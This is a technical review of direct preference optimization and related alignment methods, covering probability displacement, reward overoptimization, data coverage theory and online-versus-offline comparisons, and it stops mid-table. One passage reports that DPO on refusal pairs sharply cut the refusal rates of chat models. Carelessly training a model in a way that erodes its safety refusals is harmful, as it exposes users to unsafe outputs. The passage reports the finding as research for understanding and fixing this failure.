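| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

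Some of these shifts were harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". But when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, much of the probability often went to an answer with the opposite meaning. Results were similar with IPO and with models that skipped the initial fine-tuning.

The network summarizes the context as a vector and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with Yes at (1, 0), No at (−1, 0) and Never at (−1.5, 1). Training the model to prefer No over Never then moves the context vector in the direction (0.5, −1). Adding (0.5, −1) to the context vector changes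 the score of No by −0.5, of Never by −1.75 and of Yes by +0.5. The margin between No and Never grows by 1.25, as intended. But if the three tokens started out equally likely, No drops from 33 to 25 percent and Yes rises to 68 percent. This happens because No and Never both express disagreement, so subtracting their vectors mostly cancels the agreement coordinate, and the remainder points toward Yes.

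For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. It sums the vectors along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs. Groups with higher scores lost more probability on their preferred responses, in exactly the predicted order, while the lowest-scoring groups gained probability on theirs. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the outcome.

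The same effect weakened safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each generate two responses per request, and labeled refusals as preferred. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out requests. The reference policy and the sampling policy were the same model, so a mismatch between them at the start can't explain the drop. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest similarity score (adjusted for length) raised refusal rates instead. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses also raised them, but by less.

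These datasets were deliberately narrow. DPO works well enough on general instructions that Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign there. Still, the problem has persisted despite several attempts to fix it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO update can move probability to outputs that are neither preferred nor rejected, especially those that were already likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists 11 papers that report the phenomenon and proposes another change to the loss.

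### Overoptimization without a reward model

Overoptimization was first measured carefully in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, used its labels to train a second reward model, and optimized policies against the second. With d for the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref), the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

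R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The score rises at first and then declines.

DPO trains no separate reward model, so it is not obvious that it should behave this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that stops widening a pair's margin once it is large enough. The experiments used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of β and 92,000 pairs of Reddit TL;DR summaries. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the shape of the curves matters more than any single value.

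With all three losses, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Under the looser constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept rising. The decline began before the models had seen most of the training pairs even once, so repetition can't be the cause. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and declined almost immediately. IPO reached lower divergences, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline, which fits its finite target. The comparison at equal β is rough, though, because the same β does not impose the same restraint in different losses.

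The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as their curve, so the match is weak evidence that both kinds of training fail for the same reason. For a given model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics were of little use for predicting the decline. Correcting for response length changed the curves but did not remove the decline.

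Rafailov and colleagues also argue that some of the fall in preferred responses' probability is expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on those responses before DPO begins. The average log-ratio of policy to reference probability on them is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and must become negative if the policy departs from the reference. In the summarization runs, win rates improved at first as this average fell and got worse only later.

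The paper attributes the eventual decline to the lack of constraints on unseen responses. If a dataset contains both "y₁ beats y₂" and "y₂ beats y₁", the DPO loss is lowest when the two are equally likely. That holds whether the policy splits all its probability between them, as in (0.5, 0.5, 0), or gives nearly all of it to a third response. The paper also reports training a small recurrent network on three example sequences and a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, although the DPO runs were noisy. This confirms that the mechanism operates in a small network, but the summarization experiments don't isolate it and include no online runs.

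Gao and colleagues show that online training also overoptimizes, so these curves can't establish that offline training is worse. Nguyen and colleagues report that Tang and colleagues compared the two directly and found more degradation offline. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trains a language model to adjust sound settings on request. In its experiments, offline DPO failed to keep the required output format at low β, while GRPO produced it 100 percent of the time even at β = 0. GRPO samples from the current policy, but it also uses a different loss and reward, so we can't attribute the gap to fresh samples alone.

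### How much the data must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about the unseen response. It measures coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and assumes that the reference policy generates the training responses. Global coverage means that this ratio is at most a constant C for every policy and response. A policy can put all its probability on one response, so C must be at least 1 divided by the smallest reference probability. In the three-response example, that is 5. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, and C must be at least that large. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, so its constant can be far smaller.

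Both proofs assume that the learned rewards are accurate on typical reference responses, with a root-mean-square error of at most δ. For DPO, the learned reward is the implied reward, which equals β times the log-ratio plus β log Z(x). This assumes more than preference data can provide, because the data can determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

Even so, DPO can fail without global coverage. Take three responses, of which the reference policy produces only two, and set Z(x) to 1. Suppose the implied rewards of those two are both too low by δ. The third response contributes nothing to the average error, so the assumption holds. The two responses the reference policy produces each have exp(−δ/β) times their optimal probability, and the third gets the rest. With δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, that is 39 percent. Since the third response's reference probability is zero, the KL divergence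 is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity. A similar construction works for IPO.

RLHF avoids this outcome if its reward model's output is bounded between −R and R. The policy that maximizes the learned reward minus the KL penalty must score at least as high on that objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. Its average reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. Only policies within that limit matter, so local coverage is enough. The gap between RLHF's objective value and the best possible one is then at most proportional to the local constant times δ. DPO has a similar guarantee, but with the global constant.

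The proof of DPO's failure shows that a policy with a small training error can be arbitrarily bad, but not that training will find such a policy. The infinite divergence also depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model never assigns. If the reference gave the third response a probability of one in a million, that response would add about 5 to the divergence. The global constant is still large for real models, however, which makes DPO's guarantee nearly meaningless.

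RLHF's advantage in this theory depends on the bounded reward as well as the KL penalty. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF with an unbounded reward model could fail on the same example. Developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, whereas DPO's implied reward has no built-in limit. The theorem also assumes that RLHF finds the exact optimum, which PPO only approximates. The local constant can also be large, because a modest average divergence still permits a huge ratio on a rare response.

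The three-response proof treats responses as unrelated, but real models generalize between them. Song and colleagues show that this can help. When rewards and policies depend on shared features, and the data cover those features well, DPO can raise the probability of an excellent response missing from the dataset while lowering the probability of every response in it. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, generalization was harmful instead.

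Estimating KL(π ‖ π_ref) requires responses sampled from the current policy but no preference labels, so developers can add the penalty to DPO without a reward model. Song and colleagues do this in their hybrid method, HyPO.

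## Controlled comparisons of online and offline training

The coverage theorems show that DPO can fail on a fixed dataset, but they don't measure how much worse offline training is than online training in practice. The first large experiments on this question compared PPO with DPO, which differ in so many ways that a gap between them is hard to explain. In May 2024 a group at Google DeepMind ran a more controlled comparison that used the same loss for online and offline training and changed only the source of the responses.

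### PPO against DPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested PPO, ordinary DPO and iterative DPO, in which the latest model becomes the new reference in each round. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters on dialogue and safety data, and Code Llama models with up to 34 billion parameters on programming problems.

| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
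|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from an independent reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, % of answers that are safe | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Safety, helpfulness relative to a public model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, % of introductory problems solved in 5 tries | 38.6 | not run | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests, % of problems solved with 10 submissions | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

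Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its answers were much less helpful. On the programming tasks, PPO and iterative DPO both got feedback from test cases, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain PPO's lead. On CodeContests, offline DPO used correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, and after one pass through them the model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

DPO did poorly partly because its reference policy was far from its data. With a reference model fine-tuned on general instructions, only 55.4 percent of DPO's answers were safe. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses from the preference dataset before running DPO raised the figure to 71.8 percent. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe then raised it to the 95.8 percent in the table. PPO reached 99.5 percent starting from the model fine-tuned only on general instructions.

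PPO's lead also depended heavily on tuning. With a batch size of 64, PPO solved only 18.0 percent of the introductory APPS problems, far below both the SFT model and iterative DPO. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1 percent, using larger batches raised it to 42.3 percent, and letting the reference model follow a moving average of the policy raised it to 44.4 percent.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap on general skills. They trained 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 models on five preference datasets, giving both methods the same labeled pairs, and scored the models on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It was 2.9 points better on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more than the method,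 with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

PPO differs from offline DPO in at least four respects, any of which could have produced these gains.

| | PPO | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | New ones from the current policy in every batch | A fixed set, often from other models |
| Training signal | A reward model or automatic check that can score any response | Labels on the pairs in the dataset |
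| Limit on each update | Clipped ratios, measured from the policy that wrote the batch | None |
| Credit within a response | A separate advantage for each token | One weight for the whole response |

The reward model also lets PPO train on prompts that have no labeled response pairs, which offline DPO requires. Ivison and colleagues raised accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K from 46 to 62 percent by running PPO on the benchmark's training prompts with a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

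### The same loss with and without fresh samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed most of these differences by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. Their four public datasets were OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's separate sets of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena.

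For each dataset they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates which response is better. Like the gold reward model of Gao and colleagues, it stood in for human judges. It relabeled all the training pairs and later evaluated the finished policies. Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to the relabeled pairs. Online training first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, the smaller preference model labeled one as preferred, and the IPO loss was computed on that new pair. The policies also had 770 million parameters, and the reference stayed fixed at the SFT model in both cases. Neither method used clipping or token-level advantages.

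Both methods therefore started from the same labels. During training, the online policy never had access to the golden model, only to a smaller model that imperfectly approximated it. Online training here lacked the source of new information that gives it an advantage in much of reinforcement learning, where an agent can try things and observe the true reward.

The evaluation plotted win rate against KL(π ‖ π_ref), because a policy can look better just by moving further from the SFT model. Each win rate was the share of 2,048 prompts on which the golden model preferred the policy's response to that of a strong baseline, which was itself trained online against the golden model. Both methods eventually overoptimized. At equal divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their peak win rates were higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness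 and smaller for the other two.

Tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because the offline curves combine runs with several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs all used one configuration.

### Why the online policies did better

An online run produces responses from many successive versions of the policy, so its data might simply be more varied. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run, along with the smaller model's labels, and training a new policy on the saved pairs. Replaying them in their original order reproduces the online run, because the new policy starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. Replaying them in random order keeps the same responses and labels, but puts some responses from late in the online run at the start of training, when the policy would hardly ever produce them.

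The shuffled runs, which used a random order, did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where they came close to the online result. So the match between the responses and the policy at each step also mattered, because the variety of the responses and the preference model's labels can't account for the whole gap. Performance dropped only with more than a small amount of shuffling, which suggests that somewhat stale responses are good enough.

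Poor responses in the original datasets were another possible cause. To test this, the researchers generated response pairs from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly, leaving it far below the policy that generated the data. IPO's theory predicts an improvement over that policy, but it assumes the policy can produce every possible response. A highly trained policy concentrates on a narrow set of responses, and the SFT model rarely produces any of them.

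Further datasets separated the effect of response quality from the effect of distance to the starting policy. Pairing a response from the online policy at step 800 with one from step 4,000 gave a clear contrast but poor results. Pairing an SFT response with one from step 800 worked much better. The original datasets did about as well, and were also close to the starting policy because the SFT stage had trained on both responses in every pair. Offline training worked best with data near the starting policy, but it still did worse than online training.

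Poor classification of good and bad responses does not seem to explain why offline policies perform worse. A policy classifies a pair correctly when its margin favors the better response. On the original pairs, offline policies reached 60 to 70 percent accuracy, while online policies stayed around or below 50 percent and still wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy also correlated little with win rate, in line with what Rafailov and colleagues found on summarization.

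The researchers next tested whether the loss explained the gap between online and offline training. IPO pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, but in these runs the probability of the preferred responses fell too, most sharply offline. The researchers replaced IPO with Best-of-2, a loss that only raises the probability of the better of two responses. Online training still did better than offline training on summarization and one other task, and the two were about equal on Chat Arena. But with Best-of-2, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so the order of the data hardly mattered, whereas it had mattered with IPO.

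This difference may come from the rejected responses, although the study did not test that directly. If the policy gives a rejected response a probability of 0.4, cutting that probability by a factor of ten widens the margin by 2.3 and frees 36 percentage points for other responses. If the probability starts at 0.001, the same cut widens the margin equally but frees less than a tenth of a percentage point. Rejected responses from the current policy are ones it is likely to produce, so lowering their probability changes its output more.

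The gap between online and offline training shrank only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank faster on two of the three tasks tested, so the exact order of the data may matter less for large models.

The study's design limits how far its results apply. It left out PPO because there is no obvious way to run PPO's loss on a fixed dataset, so its results don't cover clipping. All evaluation used training prompts, the judge was a model, and even the largest policies were small and weak by current standards. The study also compared methods at equal KL rather than equal compute, and online training needs more compute.

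### Replications and exceptions

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, found the same ranking with DPO. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using the same starting SFT model, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps for online and offline DPO. For online DPO, they sampled 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original preference pairs, and kept the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's consistently across three training runs.

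Their procedure is not fully online, because it draws the responses from the policy that starts each round. When that policy is the SFT model, the new pairs are close to the reference, but they aren't updated as the policy changes. In a follow-up experiment, the original dataset also came from the SFT model, and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO from the SFT model then only matched offline DPO. Much of the gap between online and offline DPO in the first experiment may therefore have come from the distance between the human preference data and the SFT model.

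A second round, starting from the offline DPO model, still improved results in both experiments. That round also made the DPO model the new reference, so some of the gain may come from the new reference rather than the fresh responses.

In image generation, too, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO did better with images generated by the model being trained than with an existing dataset. Plain fine-tuning did better with the dataset, because the dataset's images were generally better than the model's own.

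Weak models can also do worse when trained on their own output. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO on existing responses from the UltraFeedback dataset with DPO on responses from the model being trained. The same preference model labeled both sets. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Model | Before this round | Existing responses | The model's own responses |
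|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, first round | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, second round | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The second Zephyr round started from the model already trained on UltraFeedback, and by then the model's own responses were more useful for training. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples of good behavior and later benefits more from comparisons among its own best attempts. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also notes that online preference training is limited by what the model can already produce. If none of Phi-2's responses is good, choosing the better of two still doesn't give it a good example to learn from.

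These results fit those of Tang and colleagues better than they first appear to. In the DeepMind experiments, the SFT model had already trained on responses from all four datasets, so it could write similar responses from the start.

### Did weaker regularization cause the gap?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the KL penalty. They argue that offline losses constrain the policy poorly because the training responses don't come from the policy itself, so overoptimization sets in sooner. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because their online and offline runs used the same regularizer and still differed.

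That argument is weaker than it looks because two runs with the same regularizer can be constrained to quite different degrees. DPO's squared-margin term acts like a KL penalty only on responses from the current policy. Swamy and colleagues make a better argument from experiments in which adding a true KL penalty to DPO improves offline training, though not enough to fully match online methods. They also point to SimPO, which does well on several benchmarks even though its loss has no reference policy. Poor regularization probably explains part of the gap between online and offline training, but these experiments do not measure how much.

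### What a separate reward model adds

A reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. The proof for DPO also assumes that the policy network can represent that optimum.

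They suggest that the gap arises in practice because judging a summary is easier than writing one. A network may therefore need fewer examples to learn a good reward model than to learn a good policy, and online training turns the reward model into a policy. In their tests, ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implied reward did, although both started from the same SFT model and used the same data. The ordinary reward models were also better at picking the best of many sampled summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size, which supports the idea that judging is the simpler task here.

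Adding prompts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the number of pairs for online DPO but barely changed its win rate.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that using a separate reward model can also hurt performance. Their paper, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies misspecification, where a network can't represent the function it is supposed to learn. They score each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty, and first assume unlimited data and perfect optimization.

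| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good as DPO | Either can win |

If only the policy is too limited, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose log-ratios best fit the recorded preferences, which may not have the highest value. The paper constructs a case where online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with fresh samples from a specially designed sampling method. If only the reward model is too limited, RLHF maximizes a distorted reward, while DPO avoids the problem by fitting the policy directly.

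When RLHF and offline DPO are limited in the same way, they perform equally well, but online DPO can outperform both. A model that can't fit every preference will get some wrong, and online sampling can shift its errors away from the responses the policy currently produces. This result assumes true preference labels on the new responses, whereas Tang and colleagues trained their online policies with labels from a learned model.

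Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a public model of harmlessness as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF performed better than online DPO with a perfect reward and a weak policy, but online DPO performed better whenever the reward model was weak, whether the policy was weak or strong. Both methods generated fresh responses, so these differences came from how each method used preferences.

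They suggest that this also explains why the original DPO experiments found that DPO outperformed PPO. The reward model in that comparison started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three epochs, so it may have been too weak to give PPO a fair test. This explanation came after the fact, but it fits the pattern.

With limited data, a separate reward model can have another advantage. It only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy must choose the first token before the rest exists. Take a response made of two tokens, a and then b. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of a by a factor proportional to exp(q(a)/β), where

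q(a) = β log [average of exp(r(a,b)/β) over b drawn from π_ref(b|a)].

The policy must therefore learn how good each likely continuation of a is, even if the reward follows a simple rule. Shi and colleagues construct such a two-token task, in which each token has d features but only k of them affect the reward for the first token. From n comparisons, a reward model can estimate reward differences with a squared error on the order of k log(d)/n, while DPO's error can't fall below the order of d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these bounds are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

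Achieving the smaller error in the proof requires a method that limits the number of features the reward model may use, which is generally slow to compute. The paper also proves an error bound of √(k log(d)/n) for a faster method. DPO's lower limit applies only when n is at least on the order of d², and in that range the faster method's bound is above d/n. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the faster method has lower error than DPO, although the method's actual error could be lower than its bound. In the GPT-2 experiments, with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implied reward when data were scarce.

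### Step limits and token-level credit

The evidence is strongest for the benefit of fresh samples. Tang and colleagues held the loss and reference fixed, and their shuffling test separates the effect of the responses' timing from the effect of their content. The evidence for using a separate reward model comes from theory, small experiments and comparisons of how well models judge responses. The benefit also depends on the reward model's quality, since a poor one can make results worse.

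These studies include no comparable test of clipping or token-level credit. The online IPO and DPO runs used neither and still beat their offline counterparts, so the online advantage does not depend on them. In the PPO comparisons, Xu and colleagues varied the batch size, the advantages and the reference, but not the clip. Neither they nor Ivison and colleagues compared token-level advantages with a single advantage for the whole response. PPO's largest gains were on code, where one wrong token can break a program, but token-level credit is only one possible explanation because so many other things differed.

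Ahmadian and colleagues found that removing the clip did no harm in RLHF, but their experiments drew new responses after every few updates, so the policy never moved far from its data. Step limits may still matter offline, where the dataset is fixed and the policy can keep moving away from it throughout training. None of these comparisons tested whether limiting that distance would help.

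## Stronger penalties for moving away from the reference

The simplest way to keep an offline policy closer to its reference is to raise β, which needs no change to the DPO loss. Other methods replace the log-ratio with a quantity that grows faster, estimate the KL divergence on sampled text, or penalize changes in the probabilities of the dataset's responses. These methods limit different things, and two recent methods that look like tighter constraints push the policy further from its reference.

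### Raising, scheduling and adapting β

The DPO gradient gives each pair the weight β σ(−β × margin), so β has two effects.

| Margin | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | 0.0038 | 0.0007 | almost 0 |

A larger β gives the gradient more weight at the start of training but makes it fade at a smaller margin, so raising β could increase or reduce drift, depending on which effect dominates. Chai warns in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* that a high β amplifies updates and causes excessive drift. *C2-DPO*, however, found that KL(π ‖ π_ref) fell as β rose. It ran DPO on UltraFeedback at several values of β, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, and estimated the divergence from 32 sampled responses to each test prompt. The usual optimizers divide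 each gradient by its recent typical size, which cancels much of the larger initial weight, so the earlier fading probably matters more in practice.

β can also change during training. Chai's method, DualLoop-DPO, raises it briefly on batches with uncertain preferences and uses a running estimate of the KL divergence to limit drift. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, introduce ε-DPO, which sets a separate β for each pair.

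The most recent of these methods lowers β as training proceeds. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, designed it to keep σ(−β × margin) from shrinking too far as the policy learns. After each batch their rule sets

new β = β × exp(−η [β × m − z*]),

where m is the batch's average margin, z* is a target for β × m, and η controls the speed of adjustment. With z* = 0.4 and β = 0.01, the rule starts lowering β once the average margin exceeds 40. If the margin then settled at 80, β would settle at 0.005. The rule is stable near its target only if η × z* is below 2, and runs with η = 8 did fail to track the target. LSC-DPO therefore loosens the restraint just when the policy has moved far from the reference.

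Qu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback with several starting values of β. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The SFT model scored 6.8. β-DPO, an older method, adjusts β according to the margins in each batch.

| Starting β | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
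| 0.10 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

A strong penalty was clearly harmful here, since DPO at β = 0.8 showed no measurable improvement on the benchmark. On Qwen3-8B, LSC-DPO raised the score from DPO's 17.2 to 22.1. Three fixed schedules with the same first and last β as the LSC-DPO run scored between 19.1 and 20.3, so most of the gain came from adjusting β in response to the margin rather than from simply lowering it.

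The DPO baseline was tested at five values of β, more than in many papers, but it did best at the lowest, so its true optimum may be lower still. The choice of benchmark is a bigger concern. Qu and colleagues also rescored publicly released Llama3-8B models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The SFT model scored 26.4, DPO 16.3 and IPO 13.4, and every other preference-trained model in the comparison also scored below the SFT model. A three-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is therefore weak evidence that a model is better in general.

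### Chi-squared preference optimization

A different approach changes the penalty itself. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of

z = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x),

and the logarithm grows slowly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes KL too weak to protect an offline policy from errors in what it has learned about rewards. They add the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (z − 1)² over the reference's responses. Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, it equals the average of z itself over the trained policy's responses.

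Suppose the reference produces some response once in a thousand samples, and training raises its probability to one half while scaling down all other responses proportionally. The KL divergence from the reference is then about 2.8, and the chi-squared divergence is about 249. Chi-squared reflects the statistical problem better because it limits how much errors in the learned rewards can grow when the policy changes. If those rewards have a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference's responses, their average error on another policy's responses is at most about ε times the square root of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. KL gives no comparable bound.

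The resulting method, χPO, comes from the same kind of algebra as DPO. Huang and colleagues begin with an objective that subtracts both divergences from the reward, each multiplied by β. At the optimum, the reward of every response satisfies

r(x,y) = β (z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The term that depends only on the prompt cancels when two responses are compared, as it does in DPO. The KL part is still needed because, with chi-squared alone, the best policy may give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation then fails for them. The KL part adds a logarithm, which prevents this because it goes to minus infinity at zero. Any positive weight on the KL part is enough for the theory.

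The loss is

L_χPO = −log σ( clip[ β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l) ] ),

where the clip keeps the difference between −2R_max and 2R_max, and R_max is the largest possible true reward. Past the upper limit the loss is flat, so χPO has no incentive to widen a margin forever. If R_max is 1, the gradient stops once the model predicts the recorded winner with a probability of 88 percent. Because the clip is flat on both sides, a pair that the policy orders very badly also gets no gradient.

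Under χPO, the two trained policies from the three-response example have different differences between the preferred and rejected terms, even before multiplying by β. The policy that gives the preferred and rejected responses probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 has ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, so its difference is (1.5 − 0.5) + ln 3 = 2.10. The policy that gives them 0.06 and 0.02 has ratios of 0.15 and 0.05, so its difference is (0.15 − 0.05) + ln 3 = 1.20. χPO therefore assigns the first policy a lower loss, whereas DPO assigns both the same loss.

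That only breaks the tie. The unseen response's ratio still doesn't appear in the loss, and a policy can make up the lost value by lowering the rejected response's probability further. For example, a policy of (0.06, 0.008, 0.93) has the same χPO loss as the good one. The new term also has little effect on falling probabilities. It scales the gradient on each response's log-probability by 1 + z, which is 11 for a response that has become ten times as likely but only 1.01 for one a hundred times less likely. If both responses in a pair have fallen far below the reference, as often happens with DPO, the χPO gradient is nearly the same as the DPO gradient.

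### The guarantee and the experiments

The coverage theorem in Song and colleagues' work required the data to cover every possible policy before it could promise anything useful about DPO. Huang and colleagues prove something much better for χPO. Let J be the true expected reward, without any penalty, and let π° be any policy one would like to match. With n preference pairs and a suitable β, the trained policy's J falls short of J(π°) by at most a constant times

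V e^(2R_max) √( C(π°) log(N/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of candidate policies, and C(π°) is the average of π°/π_ref over π°'s own responses. Only the coverage of the comparison policy enters the bound. If π° always gives an answer that the reference produces half the time, C is 2, however badly the data cover everything else. The theorem promises little about excellent answers that the reference almost never writes.

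The guarantee has several conditions:

- The reference policy must have generated the pairs, and the choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model with bounded rewards. For preferences that need not be transitive, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind.
- The set of candidate policies must include the optimum of the combined objective.
- For every candidate policy, β times the difference in z + log z between any two responses must be at most V. This covers responses outside the dataset.
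- The best β depends on C(π°), which a developer doesn't know.

The limit V reintroduces the problem of unseen responses. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer can measure and control V by clipping, and that excluding policies beyond it loses nothing in theory because the optimal policy stays within it. But the clip in the loss applies only to training pairs, and an ordinary neural network doesn't enforce the limit elsewhere. The exponential factor also grows quickly with the range of rewards, from 7.4 at R_max = 1 to about 22,000 at R_max = 5.

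A small example from the paper shows the effect of the stronger penalty when the learned rewards are wrong. A prompt has four responses: a common one with a true reward of ½, two rare ones with rewards of 1 and 0, and a worthless fourth. Neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward function mixes them up. When the rare responses have a probability of 5 percent each, the formulas for the optimal policies give these probabilities.

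| Policy | Common | Rare, good | Rare, bad | Worthless | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| DPO, β = 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

At β = 0.1, DPO puts nearly all the probability on the bad response, while χPO keeps most of it on the common one. Raising β to 0.56, the best value for DPO in this case, closes most of the gap. A larger β can therefore partly substitute for a stronger penalty here, but Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of β lets DPO keep up with χPO as the dataset grows and the rare responses become correspondingly rarer.

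They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit TL;DR summaries and used GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates are percentages averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
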